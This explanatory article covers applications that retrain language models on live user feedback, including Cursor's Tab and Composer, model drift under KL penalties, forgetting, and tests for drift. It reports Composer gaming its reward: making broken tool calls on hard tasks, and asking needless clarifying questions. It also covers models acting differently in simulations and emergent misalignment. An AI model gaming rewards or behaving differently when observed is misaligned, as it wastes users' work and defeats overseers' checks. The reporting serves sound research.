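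These adapters learned from people's past writing or choices. Ratings would provide much less data. Someone who gets 20 replies a day receives 7,300 a year, and at Meta's rate would heart about seven of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues needed only 50 exchanges to adapt a model to one simulated user, but their method learned from everything that user typed.

An adapter for each customer company is more promising than one for each person, because it can combine feedback from hundreds of employees who share the same documents and vocabulary. It would also keep one company's preferences out of another's answers. But within a company, an adapter trained on the finance department's conversations might still reveal private information to the sales department.

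Personal adapters pose a particular danger if they learn from approval. Williams and colleagues found that a shared model could learn to single out the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement, provided it had clues about who they were. An adapter trained only on such a user could learn the harmful habit without any clues. Tests of the shared model would also miss the habit, because it would exist only in one small file that nobody else used.

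Adapters don't ensure that gains carry over to a new model, either. The numbers in B and A correct one particular W, so if the provider replaces W, those numbers may correct errors that the new model doesn't make. When Apple let app developers train adapters for the language model on its devices in 2025, it told them to train a new one for every version of that model. The garden-centre chain could do this each time if it had saved its rated conversations, but if it had kept only the adapter, it would have to collect new ones.

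## Applications that retrain on their own users

Unlike the garden-centre chain, the code editor Cursor has enough users to train a model on their reactions. Its maker, also called Cursor, has used those reactions to retrain two of its models several times a day. The signals it has described are implicit, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion or keeps an edit.

### Tab and the value of showing nothing

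Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. According to the company post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), the model handles over 400 million requests a day. At 1,000 replies a day, the garden centre's assistant would need about 1,100 years to handle as many requests as Tab does in one day.

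Wrong suggestions distract the user, so a coding assistant needs a way to withhold them. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot used a separate filter, which calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

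Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance averages -0.15. The model maximizes its average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%, and Cursor doesn't need a second model to estimate that chance. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

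The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model had shown 100 suggestions and users had accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 25, so rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. Programmers got about as much useful help with fewer interruptions. But these figures don't show that Tab's predictions got any better, because a model that had only learned when not to make a suggestion would produce the same results.

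What counts as a rejection also depends on how developers define it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that learns from code suggestions in much the same way. It records a rejection if the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer still reading a long suggestion after ten seconds would therefore be counted as having rejected it.

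### Why the data should come from the current version

Cursor gave each new version of Tab to users before it trained the next one. Most other AI companies, Jackson and colleagues write, train on fixed datasets or on the work of paid labelers, and release a model every few months. Cursor's approach follows from the mathematics of its training method. If s is the state of the user's code, a is a suggestion and π(a|s) is the probability that the model makes it, then

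direction that raises the average reward = average of [reward × ∇ log π(a|s)].

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that would make that suggestion more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. The formula is exact only if the average is taken over "on-policy" data, meaning suggestions from the model that Cursor is about to change.

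Suppose that in some situation Tab suggests a whole function 90% of the time and a single line 10% of the time, and users prefer the line. After an update, Tab suggests the function 30% of the time and the line 70%. The old records no longer match what Tab suggests, because 90% of them concern the function. Cursor could correct for this by counting each record of the line seven times (0.7 ÷ 0.1) and each record of the function a third of a time (0.3 ÷ 0.9), but then if a user accepted the line by pressing the Tab key accidentally, that mistake would also count seven times.

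Old data can also make training overshoot. If users rejected the functions because they were too long, further training on those rejections would keep shortening the suggestions even after they were short enough.

Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, Tab would handle 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

### Retraining Composer every five hours

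Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. A programmer describes a task, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code until it considers the task done. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. But simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who gives it instructions, so in March 2026 Cursor described a way to train on real users as well. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle of about five hours:

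1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing important has got worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to people who use Cursor's "Auto" setting.

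The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The signal is still noisy, and Jackson and colleagues report needing large batches to see any progress.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post omits the starting rates, the group sizes, and how long an edit had to survive. If 80% of edits survived in the control group and the increase is relative, 81.8% survived in the test group. Detecting that difference takes about 7,700 edits in each group by the rule of thumb for A/B tests, or somewhat more because edits by the same user aren't independent. Cursor has far more traffic than that, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

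It is harder to judge whether the model got better at programming, because a model that attempts fewer difficult edits would also finish sooner and have a larger share of its edits kept. Composer learned to avoid difficult edits at one point, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they had corrected this before running the test.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

The first fault arose because Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. It learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

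Suppose a completed task earns 1 and a failed one −1. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, trying earns 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 on average. A broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Training would therefore favour a broken call on every task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, trying is better whenever there is any chance of success.

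In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but doesn't explain how in the post.

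Tab's reward contains much the same incentive, but it is helpful there because the programmer can keep typing when Tab shows nothing. If Composer responds to a request to fix a bug by asking a question, the user still has the bug after answering.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on real users, but also harder for the model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. Their argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", in which case, they write, raising it makes the model better by definition.

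Both hacks violated that condition. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the annoyance didn't affect training. Needless questions probably irritated people too, but asking them still earned the model more reward. As far as the post shows, Cursor discovered the second problem because an employee noticed a falling statistic or an alert flagged it, not because users' reactions corrected the model.

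The claim is still partly right. A live product offers many measurements that the reward doesn't include, and one of them may change suspiciously. Training on real use also removes one opportunity to cheat. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then try tricks that it wouldn't use in production.

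But users can't object to a fault they haven't noticed. If Composer writes code with a security hole and the programmer keeps it, the edit looks like a success. The customers in the simulated booking experiments rewarded false confirmations for the same reason. A hack also harms users for as long as it lasts. A broken tool call that would waste only computing time in a simulation also wastes a programmer's time in the product.

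### What made Composer differ from its base model

Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, has clearly grown apart from its base model, Kimi K2.5. The base model has 1.04 trillion weights, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, lets others download it. Live feedback probably accounts for only a small part of the difference, because Cursor had already trained Composer 2 heavily in two other ways.

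Composer 2's training began with additional pretraining, mostly on code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a test of whether this helps, using a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The researchers gave three copies different amounts of extra pretraining, then identical reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code after pretraining, the more reward it received during reinforcement learning.

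Cursor then trained the model using reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the finished product. It rewarded correct code, gave smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalized habits such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it. When the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, the team adjusted the rewards again. Cursor's employees made these corrections, so much of Composer's manner reflects their taste.

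Cursor compared the resulting model with its base model on two public tests and on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' sessions.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | No figure | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 improved most on the tasks that resemble Cursor's own work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored barely higher than Moonshot reports for the base model, Kimi. Specialisation should produce this pattern, although Cursor designed the test on which its model gained the most. Kimi's lower scores in Cursor's own runs also suggest that part of the gain comes from knowing Cursor's tools. Cassano thinks Composer would know what to do in Cursor even without a system prompt.

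Live feedback supplemented this. Sequoia Capital's other guest was Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for the training. He called live training the "cherry on top", and he and Cassano gave several reasons why it can't replace simulation.

In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task many times. Suppose it makes 16 attempts and 12 succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.75, so each success counts as 0.25 above average and each failure as 0.75 below. Comparing attempts at the same task cancels out its difficulty. A real user sees only one attempt, and if it fails, Cursor can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the task was hard. A thumbs-down on a single reply has the same weakness.

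Experiments on users are also riskier, and Cassano pointed out that nobody will give feedback on a model too poor to use. Live training can therefore only improve a model that is already good. It is also inefficient, because the training chips sit idle while users respond.

The A/B test is the only published measurement of what live feedback added, but it covers Composer 1.5, so it can't be used to calculate how much each stage contributed to Composer 2's gains. To measure that, Cursor would have to release two versions of Composer 2 that differed only in whether they had learned from live users.

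Simulation remained central to the next version, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says this model was also trained from Kimi K2.5 by the same recipe. Cursor reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, including some in which the agent has to delete a feature from a working program. Cursor also gave the model written hints during training, such as a reminder of the available tools after it called the wrong one. This resembles the research methods that learn from users' complaints, except that the hints came from Cursor rather than from users.

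### The plan to tailor Composer to organisations

In their March post, Jackson and colleagues wrote that Cursor was "exploring" ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work. A bank and a game studio write code differently, and each could train a version on its own programmers' reactions. If this worked, two customers of the same product would end up with different models.

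The volume of data is an obstacle. The 372 developers in Google's logs produced about 36,000 turns in nine weeks. Assuming 20,000 tokens per turn, that is 720 million tokens. Cursor uses billions for a single update, and a company with that many developers would need about 25 weeks to produce two billion. By then, most of the data would come from outdated versions of the model. Cursor would probably have to train such models much less often, or combine the organisation's data with everyone else's.

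There is no sign that Cursor had launched tailored models by December 2026. Meanwhile, it had moved towards models for a broader public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released Grok 4.5 in Cursor and through its own products. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the two companies trained the model together on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, which recorded how programmers work and interact with agents. The companies made the rest of the data broader than Composer's so that the model could also handle finance, legal work and other office tasks.

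So Cursor's users helped train a model that people can use without Cursor, much as conversations with a custom GPT can help train OpenAI's shared models. Cursor couldn't use Composer 2.5's weights directly in the new model, but it could reuse the interactions it had stored.

An earlier copy of Cursor's own codebase accidentally ended up in the training data. Cursor left CursorBench out of its published comparison because the benchmark's tasks come from that codebase. A company that uses a benchmark built from its own code to approve each new version needs to keep that benchmark out of the data it collects from its staff.

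Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had finished acquiring it. In July, Cursor had promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that model's size. The menu on its website still listed Composer in August, but by 4 November the menu on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok. Composer may still have been available elsewhere in the product.

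According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the latest joint model uses a new, larger base, and its reinforcement learning focused on problems that take many hours. Neither Grok announcement mentions live retraining or versions for particular organisations. On 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor had become Grok Build but kept its agent harness, the software around the model.

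It is therefore unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. Cursor remains the best-documented example of an application that retrained its own model on live use, but the evidence dates from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

### Companions, customer service and BlenderBot

Cursor's competitor GitHub also trains its own models for code suggestions, but has described a more cautious use of live behaviour. GitHub first trained Copilot's model for suggesting the next edit on examples of good edits. A model can't learn what makes a suggestion bad from such examples, so GitHub then used reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader scoring the model's suggestions. For another model, GitHub used users' behaviour to measure success. *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". The second figure is more informative,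 because accepting a closing bracket raises the acceptance rate as much as accepting a whole function, even if the programmer later deletes the function.

Companion chatbots produce no finished work to inspect, so their makers often measure how long people stay. For the companion app Chai, Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on automatic labels from users' behaviour (*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). The chatbot produced several replies to each message, and the reward model rejected the low-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The feedback changed which replies people saw but left the chatbot's own weights unchanged.

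Longer conversations benefit the company, but someone may talk to a companion chatbot for hours because it helps or because they can't stop. Meta's team for AI characters gave signals such as conversation length only a minor role in training.

In customer service, a short conversation may mean that the assistant solved the problem or that the customer gave up. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb avoided this ambiguity by using feedback from its own support agents to improve the system that assists them. The agents chose between two suggested replies, recorded whether they had used one and why, and pointed out irrelevant or missing reference material. In a pilot, they adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions, and the time between retrainings fell from months to weeks. The agents are trained and know the customer's case, which few annotators do. However,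 an agent can approve a reply that leaves the customer unhappy.

In August 2022 Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to people in the United States, who could rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Meta then trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to take part. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the methods developed to learn from helpful users without learning from those who were trying to provoke toxic replies. People preferred BlenderBot 3x to BlenderBot 3 in conversation, and it gave safer answers in difficult situations.

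| Application | What its maker learned from | Type of signal | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Implicit | Weights, every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Edits and users' responses | Implicit, as far as Cursor has disclosed | Weights, about every five hours |
| Copilot's next-edit model | An automatic grader's scores | Neither | Weights |
| Chai | Users' behaviour in the chat | Implicit | Which reply the user sees |
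| Meta's AI characters | Annotators' choices, with predicted user reactions in a smaller role | Both | Weights, with each version |
| Airbnb's support tool | Staff's choices and their use of suggestions | Both | Its models, every few weeks |
| BlenderBot 3x | Conversations and thumbs from the public | Mostly ratings | Weights, in a new version |

The entry for Composer is uncertain because Cursor keeps its reward secret. Cassano told Sequoia Capital only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced. Those signs could include thumbs ratings, but the A/B test used only behavioural measures.

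### Why coding suits this method

Programming suits live retraining partly because the feedback is quick. Cursor usually learns within an hour how a user reacted to an edit Composer suggested, and Tab gets a reaction in seconds. If someone prunes a lilac on bad advice, the garden centre may not hear about it, if it hears at all, until the following spring.

Programmers also do their work inside Cursor, so it can check whether an edit is still there later. That is a better test than how the user felt on first reading it. Programmers have reason to throw away code that doesn't work, and they can usually find out by running it. Flattering them about their design doesn't change whether the code passes its tests. Airbnb's agents can't run a draft to test it, so they have to rely on their own judgment.

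Automatic checks also make the method safer. Before each release, Cursor could test the new version on coding tasks whose results don't depend on user approval. OpenAI had no such check for flattery when it updated GPT-4o. Developers of a companion app would find one even harder to build, because there is no agreed test of whether a conversation was good for someone.

These advantages are weaker for faults that take time to appear. Code can survive for months before anyone finds that it is insecure or hard to maintain, but a model retrained every five hours is rewarded for it long before then. A company could wait several weeks before counting an edit as successful, but by then it would have long since replaced the version of the model that made the edit.

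Longer tasks create the same conflict. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before the user looks at the result. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging finished work. Cassano was trying to shorten Cursor's cycle at the time of the interview, but expected to have to lengthen it again, because a five-hour cycle would end before a six-hour task produced a result.

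## How far an application's model drifts and how to test it

At one release every five hours, Cursor could train 33 versions of Composer in a week, each on people's reactions to the previous version. These small steps might add up to a large drift from the base model or almost none, depending largely on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference.

### The reference model sets the limit

As in the earlier lilac example, the best possible assistant under a KL penalty follows the rule

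new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is the price of moving away from the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. At the best point, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. So the quantity reward − β × log(new probability / reference probability) must be the same for every reply, and solving for the new probability gives the rule. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the solution is unique, physicists have long known it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

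Suppose the garden-centre assistant ends 1% of its replies with a friendly sign-off, and customers' ratings give those replies a reward advantage equal to β. Training then multiplies the odds of a sign-off by e, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 1:99 to 2.72:99, so about 2.7% of replies end with a sign-off.

The chain now collects more ratings and trains again. If the penalty is still measured against the original model, the rule has the same inputs and gives the same result. If each round measures the penalty against the previous checkpoint instead, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 each round.

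| Round | Sign-offs if the reference is the original model | Sign-offs if the reference is the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60% |

The number of ratings doesn't by itself determine whether the effects of use accumulate in the model. With a fixed reference, more ratings make the reward estimate more accurate, but the sign-off stays at 2.7%. If the reference moves, five rounds have the same effect as one round with β cut to a fifth of its value.

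A developer who looks only at the penalty for each round could easily miss this. The five KL values in the right-hand column add up to 0.31, while the KL between the final model and the original is 2.09. The sum is smaller because each round's penalty covers only the small change made in that round, and small changes get disproportionately small penalties.

In Meta's heart experiment, the penalty measured the distance from the base model. The moderate version said "bye" in 2.0% of replies instead of 0.72%, which multiplies the odds by 2.8. Its training therefore had about the same effect as one round in the example. Five such rounds, each with the previous checkpoint as its reference, would have raised the rate to 56%.

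These figures are idealised. They are calculated as if every round of training reached the best possible assistant, all prompts were alike, and no other reward signal, such as one for helpfulness, counted against a needless goodbye. Real training works from a limited sample and usually stops short of the best possible assistant. Most importantly, the calculation keeps the reward advantage constant. Customers would probably tire of a goodbye under every second reply, and a reward model retrained on their ratings would stop rewarding it. Even with a fixed reference, the assistant could drift further if customers began to reward something stronger, because the best possible assistant would change with their ratings. Release tests like Cursor's could also stop the drift if one of them counts sign-offs.

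A moving reference isn't necessarily a mistake. If the answer that started at 1% were the correct date for pruning lilacs, raising it to 60% would be an improvement.

### What fine-tuning changes beyond its target

The rule applies to each prompt separately. If customers reward sign-offs only in gardening advice, then in theory the assistant's answers about sales tax do not change. But the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training on one can alter the other.

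One side effect is forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much forgetting two training methods cause. They trained copies of a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. Some copies learned by imitating example answers, and others by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning did much better on six tests of older abilities.

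Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by where the training text comes from. A task usually has many good solutions. A model that learns from its own attempts can only reinforce answers it already gives, so it tends to settle on a solution close to its starting point. A model trained to imitate example answers moves towards them even if they are far from where it started. The KL between the base model and the trained one, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. In the image experiment, the distance the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%, depending on the measure used. When the researchers constructed example answers to keep the KL as small as possible, imitating those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

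The later paper *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but its correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, object that comparisons of imitation with reinforcement learning change several things at once. They had small student models learn from larger teachers, and separately varied which of the two wrote the training text and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven tests of other abilities changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, whichever model wrote the text. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The students learned from a teacher's probabilities rather than from rewards, so the result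 doesn't refute *RL's Razor*. But it does mean that a company shouldn't count on training a model on its own outputs to protect old abilities. Keeping the learning rate low and retesting those abilities would be wiser.

Small adapters reduce forgetting but can also limit learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which learned several tasks one after another. Forgetting averaged 19.9% when training could change all the weights and 0.6% with LoRA adapters, but final average accuracy was 64.5% with full training and 59.5% with adapters. The protection is weaker on larger models. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still calls the remaining losses a critical issue, and Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters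 for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, describe substantial forgetting when adapters learn from varied or successive datasets. They suspect that unused capacity is part of the cause, because an adapter's changes typically spread over far fewer directions than its size allows.

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a model fine-tuned on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal typically complies with many more harmful requests. The effect sometimes peaks after only about 100 examples. If the garden-centre chain fine-tuned its assistant on a few hundred popular answers about pruning, it would have to check how the assistant responds to requests unrelated to plants.

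Researchers have found that a model trained only to write insecure code may go on to recommend violence or express a wish for power when asked about other subjects, a phenomenon they call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using LoRA and comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned on all six of their tests. Only two of the open models did so in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. A developer can therefore often avoid it by saving checkpoints and stopping early, but a company that retrains every few hours has no natural stopping point.

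Even a small adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that other researchers have done this with adapters of rank 1, in which B is a single column and A a single row. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, on subjects outside the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour differed greatly in what they did wrong, so a single safety score could stay steady while one fault replaced another. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers misbehaved hardly any more than before fine-tuning.

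Training on customers' ratings is unlikely to teach a model to write insecure code, but it may well favour indulgent advice. Training on harmful medical and financial advice, like training on insecure code, has caused emergent misalignment, so there is reason to test a ratings-trained model on subjects far from those that people rated.

### When the owner replaces the base model

An application can lose a year of drift in a day when the owner retires the base model, because the chain has to train on its saved ratings again from a new starting point. If the new model signs off in 1% of its replies, one round of training raises the rate to 2.7%, even if the retired assistant had reached 60%.

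The chain could transfer the sign-offs without new ratings by training the new model to imitate the old assistant's replies. This could also transfer features that nobody wanted, because a student model can pick up incidental parts of its teacher's style, as Piskorz and colleagues observed.

When an application switches to a new base model, users may notice the new model more than anything the old assistant had learned. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. While the researchers were designing the test, Google twice replaced the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro it offered to developers. In the June 2025 version, attempts to persuade someone to commit physical violence were about 50 percentage points less common than in earlier versions. An application built on Gemini could have inherited that change without any training of its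 own.

Anyone measuring drift therefore needs to know which base model the application used on each date and to start a new comparison when that model changes.

### A test an outsider can run

Asking the assistant whether it has learned from its users is useless. As Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out, the model would produce its answer with the same weights that may have changed. An outsider has to compare behaviour instead, and could do it like this:

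1. Choose the behaviour to measure before looking at any replies. Write a fixed set of prompts, some on subjects where users' approval might have had an effect and some on unrelated ones.
2. Find out which base model the application uses, and rent or download it. Give it the same system prompt and settings as far as they are known, including how randomly it picks words and whether it reasons before answering.
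3. Put the same prompts to both, several times each, in new conversations and on the same days. Save every reply with its date and the model's name.
4. Take two separate samples from the base model and compare them with each other. Any difference between them is noise.
5. Have someone score the replies without knowing which side each came from.
6. Repeat everything some weeks later with the same prompts.

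Comparing the base model with itself matters because even an unchanged model's results vary. When Kaplan sampled the same model twice on questions about whether it would seek extra power or resources, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Measurements of an unmodified model on different servers also varied by up to about 3 points.

The number of replies depends on how small a change the test should catch. The usual standard is 5% significance, meaning that an unchanged model would cause a false alarm one time in 20, and 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real change four times out of five. A difference meets that standard if it is 2.8 times its standard error. For two rates p and q, this gives

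replies per side = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8, before rounding. The "bye" rates from Meta's experiment make a realistic example. Telling 0.72% from 2.8% takes about 620 replies per side, and telling 0.72% from 2.0% takes about 1,280. With 620 replies, one side would contain four or five goodbyes and the other about 17. The formula is only approximate for counts that small, so it would be sensible to collect some more. A rise from 0.72% to 1.0% would take about 17,000 replies per side. An outsider with a modest budget can therefore detect a conspicuous habit, but not a slight one.

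These numbers are correct only if the replies are independent, but ten replies to one prompt usually resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the tester needs 1.9 times as many replies, or about 1,180 instead of 620. New prompts add more information than repeats of old ones. For this reason, Kaplan treated each question, rather than each rewording of it, as the independent unit.

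The hardest requirement is usually the system prompt, because few companies publish it. The outsider can partly get round this by testing both sides on two dates and comparing the changes:

drift = (application later − application earlier) − (base later − base earlier).

If the hidden prompt stays the same, its effect largely cancels, but the comparison needs a larger sample. When only the application's rate rises, from 0.72% to 2.8%, each of the four samples needs about 880 replies.

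A tester who tries only the default setting, with reasoning on, could miss nearly all of the drift. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that included some subtly harmful answers, and another on correct advice alone. When three quarters of the first copy's training advice was harmful, the two copies were indistinguishable on the questions about power and resources as long as they reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the copy trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the other.

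### Other reasons an assistant may have changed

Even a real difference between the application and its base model doesn't show that anyone trained on data from the application's users, because several other causes can look the same at first.

| Cause | Typical sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An edited system prompt | A sudden change for all users | Add a similar instruction to the base model and see whether it reproduces the change |
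| Memory | A change that grows as one account is used | Repeat the test from a new account with memory off |
| Routing to another model | Replies of two distinct kinds, varying with the subject or the time of day | Take samples at many different hours |
| An update to the shared model | The application and the base change together | Test the base on the same dates |
| Fine-tuning on the application's users | The application changes, even for new accounts, and the base doesn't | Examine the developer's records |

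ChatGPT's history shows how hard it is to separate these causes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to work step by step when asked to. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. A user who saw GPT-4's wrong answers might have concluded that it had become worse at arithmetic or had picked up bad habits from the public, but the scores couldn't establish either explanation.

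Whether people use a model through a website or an API can matter as much as the model's version. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 long conversations in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API, using the API versions that OpenAI provides for studying the website's models. GPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way. If the weights were the same, as the researchers assumed, then the difference between website and API had a far larger effect than Meta's training on hearts had on goodbyes. So comparing an application with its base model on a single day proves very little about drift.

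When Kirgis and colleagues retested GPT-5 under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" two months later, its behaviour had reversed. OpenAI can attach that name to a new version at any time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a sharp change in results even from "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", a dated name that should be more stable. Eight runs of an experiment showed a strong effect in May 2026, but eight identical runs in June showed none. The paper calls a silent update the "only plausible explanation". That is too confident, because an effect of exactly zero in every run could also come from a software fault, and the researchers could not inspect OpenAI's weights.

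Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also documents a change in behaviour under an unchanged model name, and treats each request's date as part of what a study measures. But *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) repeated its shopping experiments after about seven weeks and found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had become more likely to pick products from the top row of the page.

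Gradual change looks the most like learning, but it can also occur in a model with fixed weights that receives a growing record of each person's earlier conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1 as a companion. The model's responses changed steadily from week to week, and when users were distressed, it increasingly set boundaries, pushed back or referred them to help. The users' mix of moods hadn't detectably changed. Either retraining on users or the growing record could explain this pattern. Testing a new account, which has no earlier conversations, would help to tell the two apart.

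Chatbots also vary from day to day. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The study lists routing, model updates and news found through web search as possible reasons. The questions were also shuffled differently each day, which may have contributed. A tester who samples the application on Monday and the base model on Thursday could mistake this variation for drift.

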